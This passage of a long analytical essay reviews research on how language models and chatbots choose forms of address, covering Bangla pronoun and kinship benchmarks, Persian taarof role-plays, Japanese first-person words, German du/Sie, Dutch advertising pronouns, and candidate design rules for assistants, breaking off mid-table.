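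| Qwen 2.5 72B | 73% | 53% | 65% | 49% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 72% | 50% | 63% | 51% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 77% | 40% | 62% | 44% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 66% | 38% | 55% | 43% |
| Llama 3 8B | 61% | 25% | 46% | 32% |
| Guessing | 42% | 25% | 35% | 25% |

Gemma 3 27B, a fairly small model that anyone can download, did as well on pronouns as the best commercial model, but it solved only about half the family puzzles. Claude Sonnet 4 solved 89% of the puzzles but did worse than Gemma on pronouns. Working out how people are related is evidently a different skill from knowing how to address them.

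Llama 3 8B scored 46%, which is above chance, but it did no better than guessing on names, kinship terms and titles. These items are harder partly because many of the terms depend on religion. A Muslim calls his father's sister *fupu* and a Hindu calls her *pishi*, and in some items the only clue to religion is a name such as Arnab Roy. Eleven of the twelve models confused the two sets of terms mainly in one direction, with a split of 51 to 5 for DeepSeek V3.1.

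The paper is inconsistent about which group was given the other's terms. Its text says that models gave Hindus Muslim terms, but the definitions under its table of results describe the opposite. Giving Hindus Muslim terms would suggest that models follow the usage of Bangladesh's Muslim majority, while the opposite might mean that they learned much of their Bengali from India. A developer would want to know which it was before letting an assistant address people with kinship terms such as "aunt".

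### Too much respect

Most of the twelve models made significantly more over-polite errors than under-polite ones. DeepSeek V3.1 and Gemma 3 12B often chose *apni* where a Bangladeshi would say *tumi* or *tui*. Under-polite errors were rare in every model family.

The models made more errors when an elder spoke to someone younger and in informal settings. In one such item, a neighbour's little girl visits a woman named Afrin, who affectionately tells her a funny story from school. Calling the girl *apni* would sound like a joke. Models did better in offices and universities and when a younger person addressed an elder. For all twelve models, the error rate varied significantly with the speakers' relative ages and with the setting. It didn't vary significantly with gender for any model, and it varied significantly with the tone of the conversation only for DeepSeek V3.1 and Gemma 3 12B.

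These results overlap more than they seem to. A program that always answered *apni* would make only over-polite mistakes, mostly when elders talk to children and when friends talk to each other. It would also score very well on conversations between employees and bosses without using any information about rank. A model's good score when a nurse addresses a senior doctor is therefore weak evidence that it understood the hierarchy.

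The order of the options is another possible cause. In the prompt template and the example pronoun items, *apni* is always option A, *tumi* B and *tui* C. Models sometimes choose an option because of its position, as the Korean-trained EXAONE 3 did on sentence endings, and a model that tended to choose A would look over-polite on this test. Position probably doesn't explain the whole pattern, but shuffling the options would be an easy check.

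### Why models might lean towards *apni*

Sijan and colleagues suspect that models learn Bangla mainly from formal or translated text, which contains few examples of parents scolding teenagers. Even if *apni* has only a moderate majority in that text, a model could exaggerate it, as Sennrich's subtitle-trained system did with familiar German address. Nobody has checked this hypothesis against the models' training text.

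A scarcity of informal text may not fully explain why models write formally in Bangla. English has plenty of informal text, yet *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) reports that models write rather formally even when the prompt sets a neutral context, much as they do for news or school. According to *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), models that edited people's essays cut the pronouns by 40% to 60% and made the style more formal and impersonal. Neither paper is about forms of address, but something other than scarcity makes models formal in English, and it could do the same in Bangla.

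Later training seems the most likely cause. If the people who compare answers mind an unexpected *tui* more than a needless *apni*, their choices will train the model to err towards formality. The closest evidence concerns dialect, which isn't the same thing as formality. *Rejected Dialects* (2025) examined reward models, programs that score answers during this kind of training. They generally gave higher scores to replies in White Mainstream English, even when the prompt was in African American Language. *The Dialect Tax* (2026) found less consistent results, with every reward model scoring different dialects higher on different topics.

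Later training also affects models differently. *Whose Norms?* (2026) compared models before and after instruction tuning, which teaches them to follow requests. After tuning, Llama and, to a lesser extent, Qwen were more likely to let personal preferences override cultural norms, while DeepSeek and Mistral were more likely to follow the norms. In *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025), tuning changed GPT-3.5's style mainly in fiction and had little effect on its press and academic writing. A single explanation based on cautious training may therefore not fit twelve models from six companies.

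Both causes may contribute, and a fairly small experiment could separate them. Meta and Google publish Llama 3 and Gemma 3 with and without the later training. The untuned versions don't answer questions reliably, so researchers would have to compare the probabilities the models assign to the mother's line with each pronoun. If the untuned model already favours *apni*, the cause is in the text it learned from, and if only the tuned one does, the cause is the later training. Researchers could also compare a reward model's scores for replies that differ only in the pronoun and its verb, or train a model on more informal Bangla and see whether it makes fewer errors.

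### Certainty where people accept two answers

For six of the models, Sijan and colleagues could also see the probability of each option. Suppose the log-probabilities for *apni*, *tumi* and *tui* are −7, −0.02 and −4.5. The corresponding probabilities are 0.0009, 0.9802 and 0.0111, and dividing 0.9802 by their sum gives *tumi* a share of 98.8%. The researchers recorded the largest share for every pronoun item, then compared the 433 items that have one acceptable answer with the 157 that have two.

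A model that reflected the annotators' tolerance would give its top pronoun a smaller share when two pronouns are acceptable. Five of the six models didn't, and their median largest share was 1.00 whether one or two pronouns were acceptable. The exception was Llama 3 8B, with a median of 0.54 on items with two acceptable pronouns. It was also the least accurate of the twelve models, so its lower share may just reflect uncertainty about which pronouns were acceptable.

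A model that puts all its probability on its first choice hasn't made a social mistake, because the prompt asked only for the letter of the correct option. A Bangladeshi who thinks *tumi* is best and *tui* acceptable would also answer *tumi* every time. But a developer might want an assistant to ask the user whenever more than one form is acceptable, and the probabilities don't identify those cases because they are just as concentrated when only one form is acceptable.

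Later training is a likelier cause here than it is for over-politeness. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026) describes common methods as concentrating probability on a single viewpoint instead of reproducing the spread of preferences in the data. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) cites evidence that choosing words more randomly afterwards doesn't restore the lost variety. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) notes that people who compare answers tend to favour typical ones, even among equally correct answers, which may be part of the cause. But it also found that some models vary too much, depending on the model and the data. Running the items on untuned models would also help answer this question.

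### Persian offers that aren't meant literally

When a taxi driver in Iran says "Be my guest this time" at the end of a ride, a foreigner might thank him and get out, but an Iranian would recognise the offer as *taarof*, a ritual courtesy, and insist on paying. By the same custom, people press food on guests who have already refused it, decline a gift before taking it and play down compliments. *Taarof* isn't always appropriate. If an employee has brought everyone a traditional tea after a meeting, for example, a chief executive who refuses a cup may seem disrespectful.

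Gohari Sadr and colleagues took 30 kinds of *taarof* from 15 academic and cultural sources and turned them into 450 role-plays. They wrote the original scenes, used GPT-4 to vary the details and asked five native speakers to review the results. About 70% of the scenes call for *taarof*, and in the rest it would be out of place. Each prompt describes the setting, who the two people are and what the other person has just said, and the model writes a reply. GPT-4 judged whether each reply matched a written description of the expected behaviour, and it agreed with human judges on 94% of a sample of 50.

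The researchers tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, DeepSeek V3, Llama 3 8B and Dorna, a version of Llama trained further on Persian. They also gave 30 of the scenes to 33 people in three groups of 11. (Heritage speakers are people who typically picked up Persian from their family while growing up in another country.)

| Who replied | *Taarof* expected | *Taarof* out of place |
|---|---|---|
| Native Persian speakers | 82% | 91% |
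| Heritage speakers | 60% | 87% |
| Non-Iranians | 42% | 82% |
| The five models | 34–42% | 76–93% |

The models did about as well as people with no Iranian background. The models' high scores in the right-hand column don't require much knowledge of Iran, because someone who had never heard of *taarof* and took every offer at face value would also do well there. As with Bangla *apni*, one habit works for half the test, though here it is the opposite habit. Native speakers also scored below 100%, so some of the expected answers are debatable.

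English prompts understate how well the models handle *taarof* for Persian-speaking users. When the researchers translated the scenes into Persian, DeepSeek V3's score on those where *taarof* was expected rose from 37% to 69%. GPT-4o gained 33 percentage points and Claude 25, but Llama gained only 13 and Dorna 11. Telling the models that the scene was in Iran had much less effect. When the country's name was removed from the English prompts, the three larger models' scores changed little, though Llama's fell by 12 points.

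### Polite in general, wrong in Iran

In one scene, a student praises a classmate's talent for handwriting. A model playing the classmate thanked the student, said the compliment meant a lot and mentioned having practised. Most English speakers would find this reply acceptable, but in Iran it is immodest, because the classmate should have played the talent down.

An automatic classifier from Intel rated 84% of Llama 3's replies as polite or somewhat polite, but only 42% of them did what Persian custom expects. The classifier responds to thanks and warm wording, while the mistake in these scenes is usually in what the speaker does, such as accepting lunch at the first offer. *Apni* would also pass any general check of politeness, even when Afrin says it to a small child.

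The models showed too much deference in the Bangla test and too little reluctance in the Persian one, so "models are too polite" isn't a safe summary of the two. A polite, slightly formal and fairly literal manner would produce both mistakes.

A reply can also pass a test for a bad reason. When a woman offered a co-worker some of her lunch, GPT-4o declined, as *taarof* requires, but explained that sharing food wasn't appropriate in Iran "given our genders". In 110 pairs of scenes that differed only in gender, GPT-4o behaved as expected 44% of the time with women and 31% with men, and Claude did so 46% and 33% of the time. Iranians may well use more *taarof* with women, but some of the expected replies relied on ideas such as men having to pay, which the researchers say have nothing to do with the custom in these scenes.

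### Teaching *taarof*

Gohari Sadr and colleagues then tried to teach the custom to Llama 3 8B, using 345 of the scenes for training and 105 for testing. The simplest method was to put 12 solved examples in the prompt. They also trained one version on good replies (supervised fine-tuning) and another on pairs of good and bad replies (Direct Preference Optimization, or DPO).

| Llama 3 8B | *Taarof* expected | *Taarof* out of place |
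|---|---|---|
| Before | 37% | 63% |
| Examples in the prompt | 58% | not reported |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 59% | 78% |
| DPO | 79% | 70% |

DPO brought a small model's scores close to those of native speakers. Scores also rose where *taarof* was out of place, so the model hadn't just learned to refuse everything, although that column covers only 27 scenes. The second row may be the most useful for developers who can't retrain a model, because a dozen examples helped almost as much as supervised fine-tuning.

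Some of the gain may be superficial. GPT-4 wrote many of the training pairs and also judged the results, so the model could have learned GPT-4's version of *taarof*. In one reply that counted as a success, the trained model offers to pay for popcorn at a cinema because the other person is "a guest in our home", a hospitality phrase that doesn't fit the setting.

Sijan and colleagues propose the same kind of training for Bangla, using pairs of replies built from the mistakes they found. It might work at least as well there, since the replies in each pair would differ only in the pronoun and its verb.

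### Choosing an option and writing a message

Models can recognise the right kinship term in a list and still fail to use it when writing. Pardasani and Singh (2026), in *Recognized but Not Produced*, measured this gap in Hindi, Tamil and Korean. Hindi speakers, for example, call a father's elder brother *tau* and younger brother *chacha*. The researchers stated the exact relationship and had models write a birthday message or wedding invitation. GPT-OSS-120B picked the right term from four options 91% of the time, but used an accepted term 36% of the time when writing. Llama 3.3 70B dropped from 78% to 24%. GLM-5.1, the best of the five models at writing, used an accepted term 72% of the time.

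The true gap is probably smaller. The multiple-choice version was easy because its wrong options weren't chosen to be tempting. Llama wrote all its Korean in the Latin alphabet, so all of those messages failed. The scoring also counted *halmeoni* as wrong for a mother's mother, though many Koreans call either grandmother that when speaking to her. But even a much smaller gap would mean that the Bangla scores overstate how well models choose the right form when they write.

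The Bangla items also state who the people are, which a model often has to infer in real conversations. *Are they lovers or friends?* (2026) asked nine models to identify the relationship between two speakers from their dialogue. The models were correct about 75% to 80% of the time in English but only 58% to 69% in Korean, where the choice of verb ending depends on the relationship. Step-by-step reasoning barely helped.

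Comparable tests in other languages are scarce. *Hindi Second-Person Honorifics Benchmark* (Karode, 2026) covers the Hindi words for "you" and is the most similar to the Bangla test. The closest Spanish work, *It's the same but not the same* (2025), is about regional varieties. Most of the models it tested could identify the use of *vos* around Buenos Aires, but that doesn't show whether they would use it with a friend and switch to *usted* for a judge. Vietnam has had a general benchmark of more than 40,000 questions since July 2026. VOV's *V-Bench launched to measure AI performance in Vietnamese* (2026) lists cultural understanding and regional variation among the benchmark's subjects, but not forms of address. Thai seems to have no test of forms of address either, although Vietnamese and Thai speakers both have to choose a word for "I" as well as for "you".

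The Bangla answers describe one standard variety of the language. Customs differ in Sylhet and Chittagong and between town and country, so a model that followed a local custom could lose marks. The researchers also dropped about 13% of their draft items, partly because people couldn't agree on an answer, so the test leaves out some of the disagreement found in everyday use.

All the models in the two main tests date from 2024 or 2025. Larger models usually beat smaller ones from the same family on the Bangla items, so current models very likely score higher. It is harder to guess whether they still tend to choose *apni* when they are wrong, but anyone could check because the items are public.

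Rerunning both tests would still leave out the most common case, in which an assistant replies to a user in its own voice. Both tests involve relationships between people. The model either answers a question about a mother and her son or plays a passenger in a taxi. An assistant replying to a Bangla message is given no such relationship. It may have no information about whether the user is 15 or 70, and no annotator has said how a machine should address a user of either age.

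## How people respond to the form a machine uses

There is no established custom for how a machine should address people, but researchers can test different forms and compare the reactions. Ollier and colleagues did this in September 2019 with 284 people in Switzerland (136 French speakers and 148 German speakers). Their chatbot, Mia, was a health insurer's prototype for answering customers' questions. Participants saw only the opening of a conversation and replied by clicking ready-made answers. The researchers randomly assigned participants to be addressed with the T form (*tu* or *du*) or the V form (*vous* or *Sie*) and kept the rest of the script the same.

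Mia used a fixed script, not a language model, so it couldn't slip from *Sie* to *du* or adapt to the user's form of address. Participants also had nowhere to type a pronoun. Sessions averaged less than six minutes, including the questionnaire, so the results are about first impressions.

### What people said they wanted and how they rated Mia

In the questionnaire, people rated which form they would prefer Mia to use, with higher numbers meaning the V form. French speakers averaged 7.18 and German speakers 4.72. The paper gives the scale as 1 to 7 in its list of measures but 1 to 11 in its text. It must be 1 to 11, because the French average is above 7. The midpoint is then 6, so French speakers leaned towards *vous* and German speakers towards *du*, each by a little over one point.

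Individual answers varied widely around those averages. The published standard errors imply a standard deviation of roughly 3.7, which is larger than if the answers had been spread evenly over the scale, so many people must have chosen answers near one end or the other. Age, gender and the form Mia had just used made no significant difference to the stated preference. The German version of the question, as printed in the paper, itself addresses readers as *Sie*.

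Participants also rated Mia on eleven outcomes, including how human it felt, how far they trusted it, how useful it seemed and whether they would recommend it. The pronoun had no significant overall effect on these ratings (*p* = 0.52; chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about half the time), and there was no sign that its effect differed between the two languages (*p* = 0.89). Ollier and colleagues had predicted that *vous* would raise the ratings among French speakers and *du* among German speakers.

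They did find a four-way interaction, in which the effect of the pronoun depended on language, age and gender together (*p* = 0.005). It appeared in nine of the eleven outcomes, all except privacy concern and ease of use. The table shows it for the question about recommending Mia, which people answered on a scale from 0 to 9. Each figure is the change in score for each additional ten years of age.

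| Participants | Mia used the T form | Mia used the V form |
|---|---|---|
| French-speaking women | −0.67 | +0.68 |
| French-speaking men | +0.06 | −0.55 |
| German-speaking women | −0.27 | +0.14 |
| German-speaking men | −0.69 | +0.21 |

The German results in the table are plausible. Older people, especially men, were less keen on a Mia that said *du*, and German etiquette would normally leave it to them to offer it. With *Sie*, age made little difference. The French results are odder, because older women responded better to *vous* and older men responded worse. Ollier and colleagues note that French speakers of all ages said they preferred *vous*, and suggest that people's stated preferences don't match their reactions in a real situation. That may be true, but the French pattern could also be partly due to chance.

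### Why a four-way interaction needs a second experiment

Two pronouns, two languages and two genders make eight groups of about 35 people. Within each group, the analysis estimates how the score changes with age, which gives the eight figures in the table. The interaction is a difference between differences between those figures. The first step is to subtract the T figure from the V figure in each row:

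- French-speaking women: 0.68 − (−0.67) = 1.35
- French-speaking men: −0.55 − 0.06 = −0.61
- German-speaking women: 0.14 − (−0.27) = 0.41
- German-speaking men: 0.21 − (−0.69) = 0.90

The gap between women and men is 1.35 − (−0.61) = 1.96 in French and 0.41 − 0.90 = −0.49 in German. The difference between those gaps, 1.96 − (−0.49) = 2.45, is the four-way interaction.

Each of the eight figures typically has a standard error of about 0.26, and combining them raises it to about 0.74. The combined figure, 2.45, is still 3.3 standard errors from zero, so chance is not an obvious explanation. But the model included 15 effects, and a strict correction for testing that many would require *p* to be below 0.05/15 = 0.0033. Here it is 0.005. Ollier and colleagues had predicted that age and gender would matter jointly, but not in which direction, so almost any large enough pattern would have confirmed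 their hypothesis.

Participants who liked Mia tended to like everything about it, so the nine outcomes are not nine separate confirmations. With a correlation of 0.89 between trust and willingness to cooperate, for example, a chance pattern in one would very likely show up in the other.

The follow-up comparisons between pairs of groups are also weaker evidence than they seem. Nine were significant, but six of these compared French-speaking women who got *vous* with German-speaking men who got *du*. Those groups differ in language, gender and pronoun, so the comparison can't isolate the pronoun's effect. Only one of the nine compared people of the same language and gender who got different pronouns. In that comparison, French-speaking women's willingness to recommend Mia rose with age under *vous* relative to *tu*.

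Ollier and colleagues advise designers to find out users' age and gender early in the conversation and adapt the language accordingly. On this evidence, saying *tu* to a French-speaking man of 65 would be rash. In a second experiment, researchers would have to predict the French pattern in advance and recruit many more people, preferably in France as well as Switzerland.

### What people call the machine

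Almost all Germans who have used AI address it as *du*. *Duzen oder siezen, loben oder schimpfen?* (2024), a press release from the German digital industry association Bitkom, reports a telephone survey of 1,005 people. Of the 46% who had used an AI such as ChatGPT, 99% said *du* to it and 1% said *Sie*.

Survey respondents reported how they talk to the AI or give it commands, not how they want it to talk to them, so the results don't show that an assistant should say *du* back. The two needn't match. Under the older European custom, a customer said T to a waiter and expected V in return, and someone who thinks of an AI as a tool or a servant could reasonably do the same. Users also needn't worry about who may offer *du*, since a program can't take offence.

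Grammar may also raise the figure. *Fass den Text zusammen* ("Summarise the text") is a *du* command, and the *Sie* version, *Fassen Sie den Text zusammen*, takes longer to type. German speakers in the Swiss experiment said how they wanted a machine to address them, and their preference for *du* was nowhere near 99%. That experiment took place in another country five years earlier, so the two results aren't strictly comparable. A survey could clear this up by asking the same users both questions.

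People can say *du* to a machine and still be polite to it. In the Bitkom survey, 45% of AI users said they usually include a "please" and 29% often say thank you, while 6% had insulted the AI at some point.

Korea Telecom's telephone assistant, Genie, speaks deferentially to callers but prompts them to speak casually to it. *How do AI and human users interact?* (Ahn, Kim and colleagues, 2024) analysed 200 calls from the first half of 2022. Genie greets callers by name with the respectful *gogaengnim* ("customer"), uses polite *-yo* endings and refers to itself with *jeo*, a humble word for "I". It then gives callers an example request to copy, which ends in *byeongyeonghaejwo* ("change it for me"). This is the casual *hae* level, which a customer would be unlikely to use with a human employee they didn't know.

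Only about 10% of callers spoke in the suggested style. In 106 of the 200 calls, the caller answered with a bare keyword, which has no verb ending and therefore no speech level. Some callers used honorifics to the machine and others didn't. The transcripts can't show whether callers liked the machine's honorifics, but they do suggest that people who are unsure how to talk to a machine may leave the politeness out.

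### A Japanese assistant's word for "I"

Japanese has many words for "I", and the one an assistant uses places it socially, as its form of address does. Fujii, Seaborn and Steeds (2024), in *Silver-Tongued and Sundry*, tested what ten of these words suggest about ChatGPT. They showed 201 people from two regions of Japan ten silent videos, each about 30 seconds long, in which a user asked "the AI" about Mount Fuji, its taste in sushi and a day at the seaside. Apart from small variations in the generated text, only the word for "I" changed. After each video, participants chose a gender and an age group for the AI and described the sort of person it brought to mind.

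*Watashi*, the standard word for "I", usually seemed ambiguous or genderless to participants when written with the Chinese character 私, though some called it feminine. The same word seemed more feminine when written phonetically as わたし, and *atashi* seemed more feminine still. *Boku* and *ore* seemed about equally masculine, although Fujii and colleagues had expected *ore* to seem more masculine.

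For the other five words, they also sorted participants' descriptions into formal ones (such as "classy" or "earnest") and casual ones (such as "frank" or "cheerful").

| Word for "I" | Gender | Age | Formal descriptions | Casual descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *watakushi* | mixed | middle-aged | 124 | 5 |
| *atakushi* | feminine | not young | 85 | 9 |
| *jibun* | masculine | adult | 69 | 18 |
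| *uchi* | feminine | young | 12 | 69 |
| *washi* | masculine | older | 21 | 49 |

*Uchi* also made 62 descriptions sound rural. The contrast in formality appeared even though every version of ChatGPT used the same polite *desu* and *masu* endings, so a developer who checked only the verbs would have missed the difference between *watakushi* and *uchi*.

The experiment probably exaggerates how much users would notice. Fujii and colleagues told ChatGPT to use the word for "I" in every reply, though Japanese speakers often leave it out. Participants also watched ten versions in a row, which draws attention to the only difference between them. They were watching someone else's conversation, and 132 of them had never used a chat AI. The formality figures are less reliable than those for gender and age because participants were not asked about formality directly. One researcher coded their free-text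 answers and checked the coding with a colleague.

An assistant can avoid most of this by not saying "I", which is easy in Japanese, but it may then seem colder. 礒部 and 島田, in *言語的共感表現と擬人化がAI対話の共感的印象に与える影響*, showed 300 people an AI's reply to someone with a problem at work or in education. Replies seemed more empathic when the AI used first-person expressions or sympathetic wording, and the two effects were additive. Seeming empathic matters when users ask for help with problems such as a difficult boss, though presumably very little when they ask about train times.

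### Advertisements in Dutch and German

Companies want to know which pronoun increases sales, so researchers have run more experiments on advertisements than on assistants. These experiments are indirect evidence about assistants, because an advertisement isn't a reply to one person.

Dutch has the formal *u* and two informal forms, an unstressed *je* and an emphatic *jij*. In *Generalizing or personalizing* (2025), de Hoop, Levshina and colleagues showed 355 people fictional advertisements for a cinema subscription, a wellness centre, health insurance and an energy supplier. Each person saw only one of the three pronouns, including in the consent form. For the two leisure services, the odds of a higher rating were about 1.6 times as high with *je* as with *u*, though the plausible range ran from almost no difference to 2.3 times. Ratings with *jij* fell in between. For insurance and energy,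 the pronoun made no detectable difference.

A further analysis split the ratings into favourable and unfavourable ones. *U* lowered the favourable ratings and seemed to raise the unfavourable ones, though the second result was less certain. The pronoun may have influenced which ratings were favourable, so comparing pronouns within each group is no longer a fair experiment and can't show that formality helps with customers who are already unhappy.

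A student also told De Hoop and colleagues that his employer had him replace every formal pronoun on its website with an informal one. They quote an investment company's page that reads as though someone had done this with *jij*. The Dutch speakers among them find the page blunt, but the same text sounds friendly to them with *je*. A developer who asks a model for "the informal pronoun" in Dutch hasn't specified which of the two to use.

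*The Impact of Formal and Informal Pronouns of Address on Product Price* (2024) tested advertisements for a laptop, a coffee machine and an exercise bike on 189 Dutch speakers. People guessed a higher price when the advertisement used the formal *u* than when it used the informal pronoun. Their opinions of the advertisement and the product didn't differ, nor did their intention to buy. The researchers ran two similar experiments, on an electric toothbrush and a robotic lawnmower, and found no significant effect in either. They left both out of the main report and put the data in a public repository. With one positive result in three experiments, the price effect is much less convincing than it looks on its own.

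The same experiment included advertisements with no pronoun, and people liked these slightly less than the ones that addressed them. The difference was larger among older participants. Leaving out the pronoun is an obvious way for an assistant to avoid choosing a form, but it's unclear whether the result applies to assistants, which can show that they are talking to the user by answering the question.

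Other Dutch results are mixed. In an experiment by Leung and colleagues (2023), 293 students chose between two restaurants, one described as warm and the other as highly skilled. Most preferred the warm one, but a slogan with the formal "your" made them almost twice as likely to pick the skilled one. That suggests matching the pronoun to the company's image. But den Hartog and colleagues (2024) found that people expected a higher salary from companies with a reputation for competence when the job advertisement used the informal pronoun. De Hoop and colleagues list three earlier studies in which the formal pronoun did slightly better overall and three in which the informal one did.

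The German evidence cited in the price study comes from interviews and observation, not experiments. House and Kádár (2020) interviewed people about translated IKEA catalogues, and many German and Hungarian speakers thought the informal pronoun was inappropriate. Truan (2022) found that companies' use of *du* went against the expectations of some German customers on Twitter, even online. People who complain on Twitter aren't typical customers, so Truan's study shows that *du* annoys some people but not how many.

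When the pronoun had any effect in the Dutch experiments, the effect was usually small and varied with the product and the measure. So a bank that switched its assistant from *u* to *je* probably wouldn't see a large change in average customer satisfaction, though customers who dislike the change may still complain.

### Japanese systems that change level

Japanese speakers often shift between polite and plain endings within one conversation, so a machine that never shifts may seem distant. Nagai, Miyamoto and Katagami (2025), in *Effects of Speech Level Shift Tested by a Non-Task-Oriented Dialog System*, tested three versions of a text chatbot on 134 people. One was always polite, one was always plain, and one shifted between the two. The chatbot followed a script about travel in which each line had a polite and a plain version.

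The shifting version of the chatbot chose between polite and plain replies based on the share of the user's messages that contained *desu* or *masu*. It replied politely if the share was at least 29.6%, the rate in recorded first conversations between students. A user with one polite message out of three (33%) therefore got a polite reply, but if the next message was plain, the share fell to 25% and the chatbot replied in plain style. The researchers also fixed the politeness level of seven of the chatbot's lines so that every user in this group would see a shift.

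In this group, 41.3% of the participants shifted level too, though some would probably have done so anyway. Participants who noticed the chatbot's shifts felt that it was paying attention to its relationship with them. But noticing wasn't randomly assigned, and people who follow a conversation closely may be more inclined to feel that way.

In *Improving User Impression of Spoken Dialogue Systems by Controlling Para-linguistic Expression*, Kawanishi, Ito and colleagues (2025) had OpenAI's language model GPT-4 speak with 33 people over three days. Its wording was polite on the first day, half polite and half casual on the second, and casual on the third. One group heard a voice trained on conversations between acquaintances, another heard a voice trained on conversations between strangers, and a third heard a voice that changed along with the wording.

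Ratings of friendliness rose from about 3 to about 4 out of 5 in all three groups, and on the last day none of the ratings differed significantly between them. With only 11 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference. It also can't show whether casual wording helped, because everyone got the same change in wording and people may have warmed to the system as they got used to it. In an earlier three-day experiment, Kageyama and colleagues included a system whose wording stayed the same, and found more improvement with the gradual change. That system picked its replies from stored examples, so the result may not hold for current assistants.

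People don't all imagine the same relationship with a machine. *Coimagining the Future of Voice Assistants with Cultural Sensitivity* (2024) asked respondents in Japan and the United States to make up conversations with a voice assistant. The Japanese respondents gave the user and the assistant a variety of politeness levels, and a fifth of them switched levels, sometimes in the middle of a conversation. In *Are polite agents always good?*, Park and Park reported a compatible result from an early Korean experiment. People generally rated polite agents more highly, but when they felt close to an agent they preferred direct requests to indirect ones.

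### Older users and different tasks

Other studies don't support a general rule that older people want more formality from a machine, though the Swiss results might suggest one. *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026) reviews experiments on how assistants communicate. In one, on a shopping assistant for older adults, small talk, encouragement and informal wording made no overall difference to how users responded.

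In *Polite or Direct?* (2022), older adults used either a smart display that followed politeness theory or one that was direct. People noticed politeness in both versions, and mentioned the greeting, the "thank you", the use of their name, the tone of voice and the pace. An older user who finds an assistant rude may be reacting to how fast it talks.

Researchers have also tried replacing older participants with simulated ones. In *Design and Evaluation of Generative Agent-based Platform for Human-Assistant Interaction Research* (2025), agents playing users of different ages judged a formal assistant clearer and an informal one more supportive. Most people would guess this result, which is a reason to check it with real older people before relying on it.

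The task often matters more than the user's age. In *Toward Metaphor-Fluid Conversation Design for Voice User Interfaces* (2025), people rated how formal they wanted a voice assistant to be, on a scale where about 4 was neutral. They wanted the most formality when looking for information (4.67) and nearly as much when the assistant had made a mistake (4.49). They were neutral for commands (3.88) and preferred a more casual assistant for social conversation (2.64). Similarly, *Why Bother Me Again?* cites a study in which a formal chatbot seemed more appropriate than a casual one only when it asked for a medical history.

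These ratings are about tone, which an assistant can adjust from one reply to the next. A pronoun is harder to adjust. A German assistant that switched between *Sie* and *du* depending on the topic would fit the ratings quite well, but each switch would seem to suggest a change in how well it knew the user.

*Why Bother Me Again?* also cites a study in which people could set a chatbot's formality and, on average, chose a level between informal and moderately formal. The spread of answers in the Swiss experiment suggests that many users of a German product would choose *du* and many would choose *Sie* if they had the option.

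## Local custom or the user's instruction as the rule

Some users of a German assistant want *du* and others want *Sie*, but few will say which they prefer before the first reply. To make the assistant predictable, a designer needs a rule for choosing between them, and at least seven are plausible.

### Seven rules and what speaks for them

Following local custom means addressing people as a polite stranger in the same country would. Users already know how to interpret those forms, and people too shy to ask for a respectful form get one anyway. It is hard to decide which stranger to copy, though. A general assistant resembles both a German bank clerk, who says *Sie*, and a member of a German internet forum, who says *du*.

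Mirroring the user means answering *du* with *du* and *Sie* with *Sie*. The message is often the only evidence about the user, and when both sides use the same form, neither claims to rank above the other. Mirroring fails where politeness requires the two speakers to use different forms. A Javanese teacher may speak *ngoko* to a student, but the student shouldn't answer in *ngoko*.

Using the formal form until the user offers the familiar one is the cautious choice, since *du* is hard to take back. But it may not occur to users that they need to make this offer to a program.

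Asking users which form they prefer is the most accurate method, and a product that stores the answer has to ask only once. However, wording the question may itself require choosing a form. German has the neutral *Lieber du oder Sie?* ("Would you prefer *du* or *Sie*?"), but Korean *Mal pyeonhage haedo dwaeyo?* ("Is it all right if I speak casually?") is already in the polite *haeyo* style.

An assistant can also avoid the choice by wording the sentence without a pronoun, as in *Gegen den Bescheid ist Widerspruch möglich* ("It is possible to appeal against the decision"). This prevents objections to the pronoun, but avoiding the choice soon gets awkward in German and isn't possible in full Japanese or Korean sentences.

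Under a house style, the developer picks one form of address for everybody. The developer knows the customers, receives the complaints and can make the chatbot match the company's letters. Customers who dislike the form can see that the company uses it with everyone, so they have less reason to take it personally.

The assistant can also follow the user's stated preference. People know best how they like others to address them, and an assistant has no social standing that *du* or *Sie* could damage. This rule doesn't help until the user states a preference.

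### Three requests

A 74-year-old retired German teacher types *Kannst du mir den Rentenbescheid erklären?* ("Can you explain the pension notice to me?"). A 15-year-old Korean boy types *Sukje jom dowajwo* ("Help me with my homework") in the casual *hae* style. An Australian sales manager asks in English for a casual email to Mr Satō, a client in Osaka, about moving Thursday's meeting to Friday. The assistant has no information about them beyond these messages.

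| Rule | German pensioner | Korean teenager | Email to the client |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local custom | *Sie* from most strangers | *haeyo* from shop staff, *hae* from an adult relative | polite endings, respectful and humble verbs |
| Mirror the user | *du* | *hae* | no answer, as the user wrote in English |
| Formal until invited | *Sie*, unless his *du* is an invitation | *haeyo* or *hapsyo* | polite endings, respectful and humble verbs |
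| Ask | *Lieber du oder Sie?* | a question that is already polite or casual | "How do you two usually write to each other?" |
| Avoid the choice | possible for a few sentences | not possible | not possible |
| House style | the developer's choice | the developer's choice | doesn't apply |
| Stated wish | none so far | none so far | "casual" |

The pensioner's case depends on what his *du* means. If he said it to a younger adult, it might well be an offer to use *du* both ways, but it is hardly evidence of how he wants an AI to address him, because 99% of the German AI users in Bitkom's survey said *du* to the AI. Suppose that half of 1,000 users would like to hear *Sie*, and that about 990 type *du*. Even if all 10 who type *Sie* want to hear it, so do 490 of the 990 who type *du* (49.5%). His *du* therefore lowers the chance that he wants *Sie* by at most half a percentage point, from 50%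 to 49.5%.

A typed *Sie* is much stronger evidence, because so few people use it with an AI. An assistant could therefore sensibly mirror *Sie* but infer nothing from *du*. However, the survey covered AI users in general. If pensioners say *Sie* to machines more often than other people do, a pensioner's *du* is more informative than the average user's.

The main danger with the Korean boy is that the assistant takes "formal" too literally. A *hapsyo* reply about his algebra would sound like an announcement at a bank. *Haeyo* is polite without being stiff, and strangers in shops use it with teenagers too. If the assistant mirrored his *hae*, it would sound like a friend or an older relative. He might enjoy that in a study app, but he hasn't asked for it.

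For the email, what matters is the manager's relationship with Mr Satō. The user has given an instruction, but English "casual" could mean any of these:

| Style | Japanese | Rough translation |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | Mokuyō no uchiawase, kin'yō ni shite mo ii? | OK to make Thursday's meeting Friday? |
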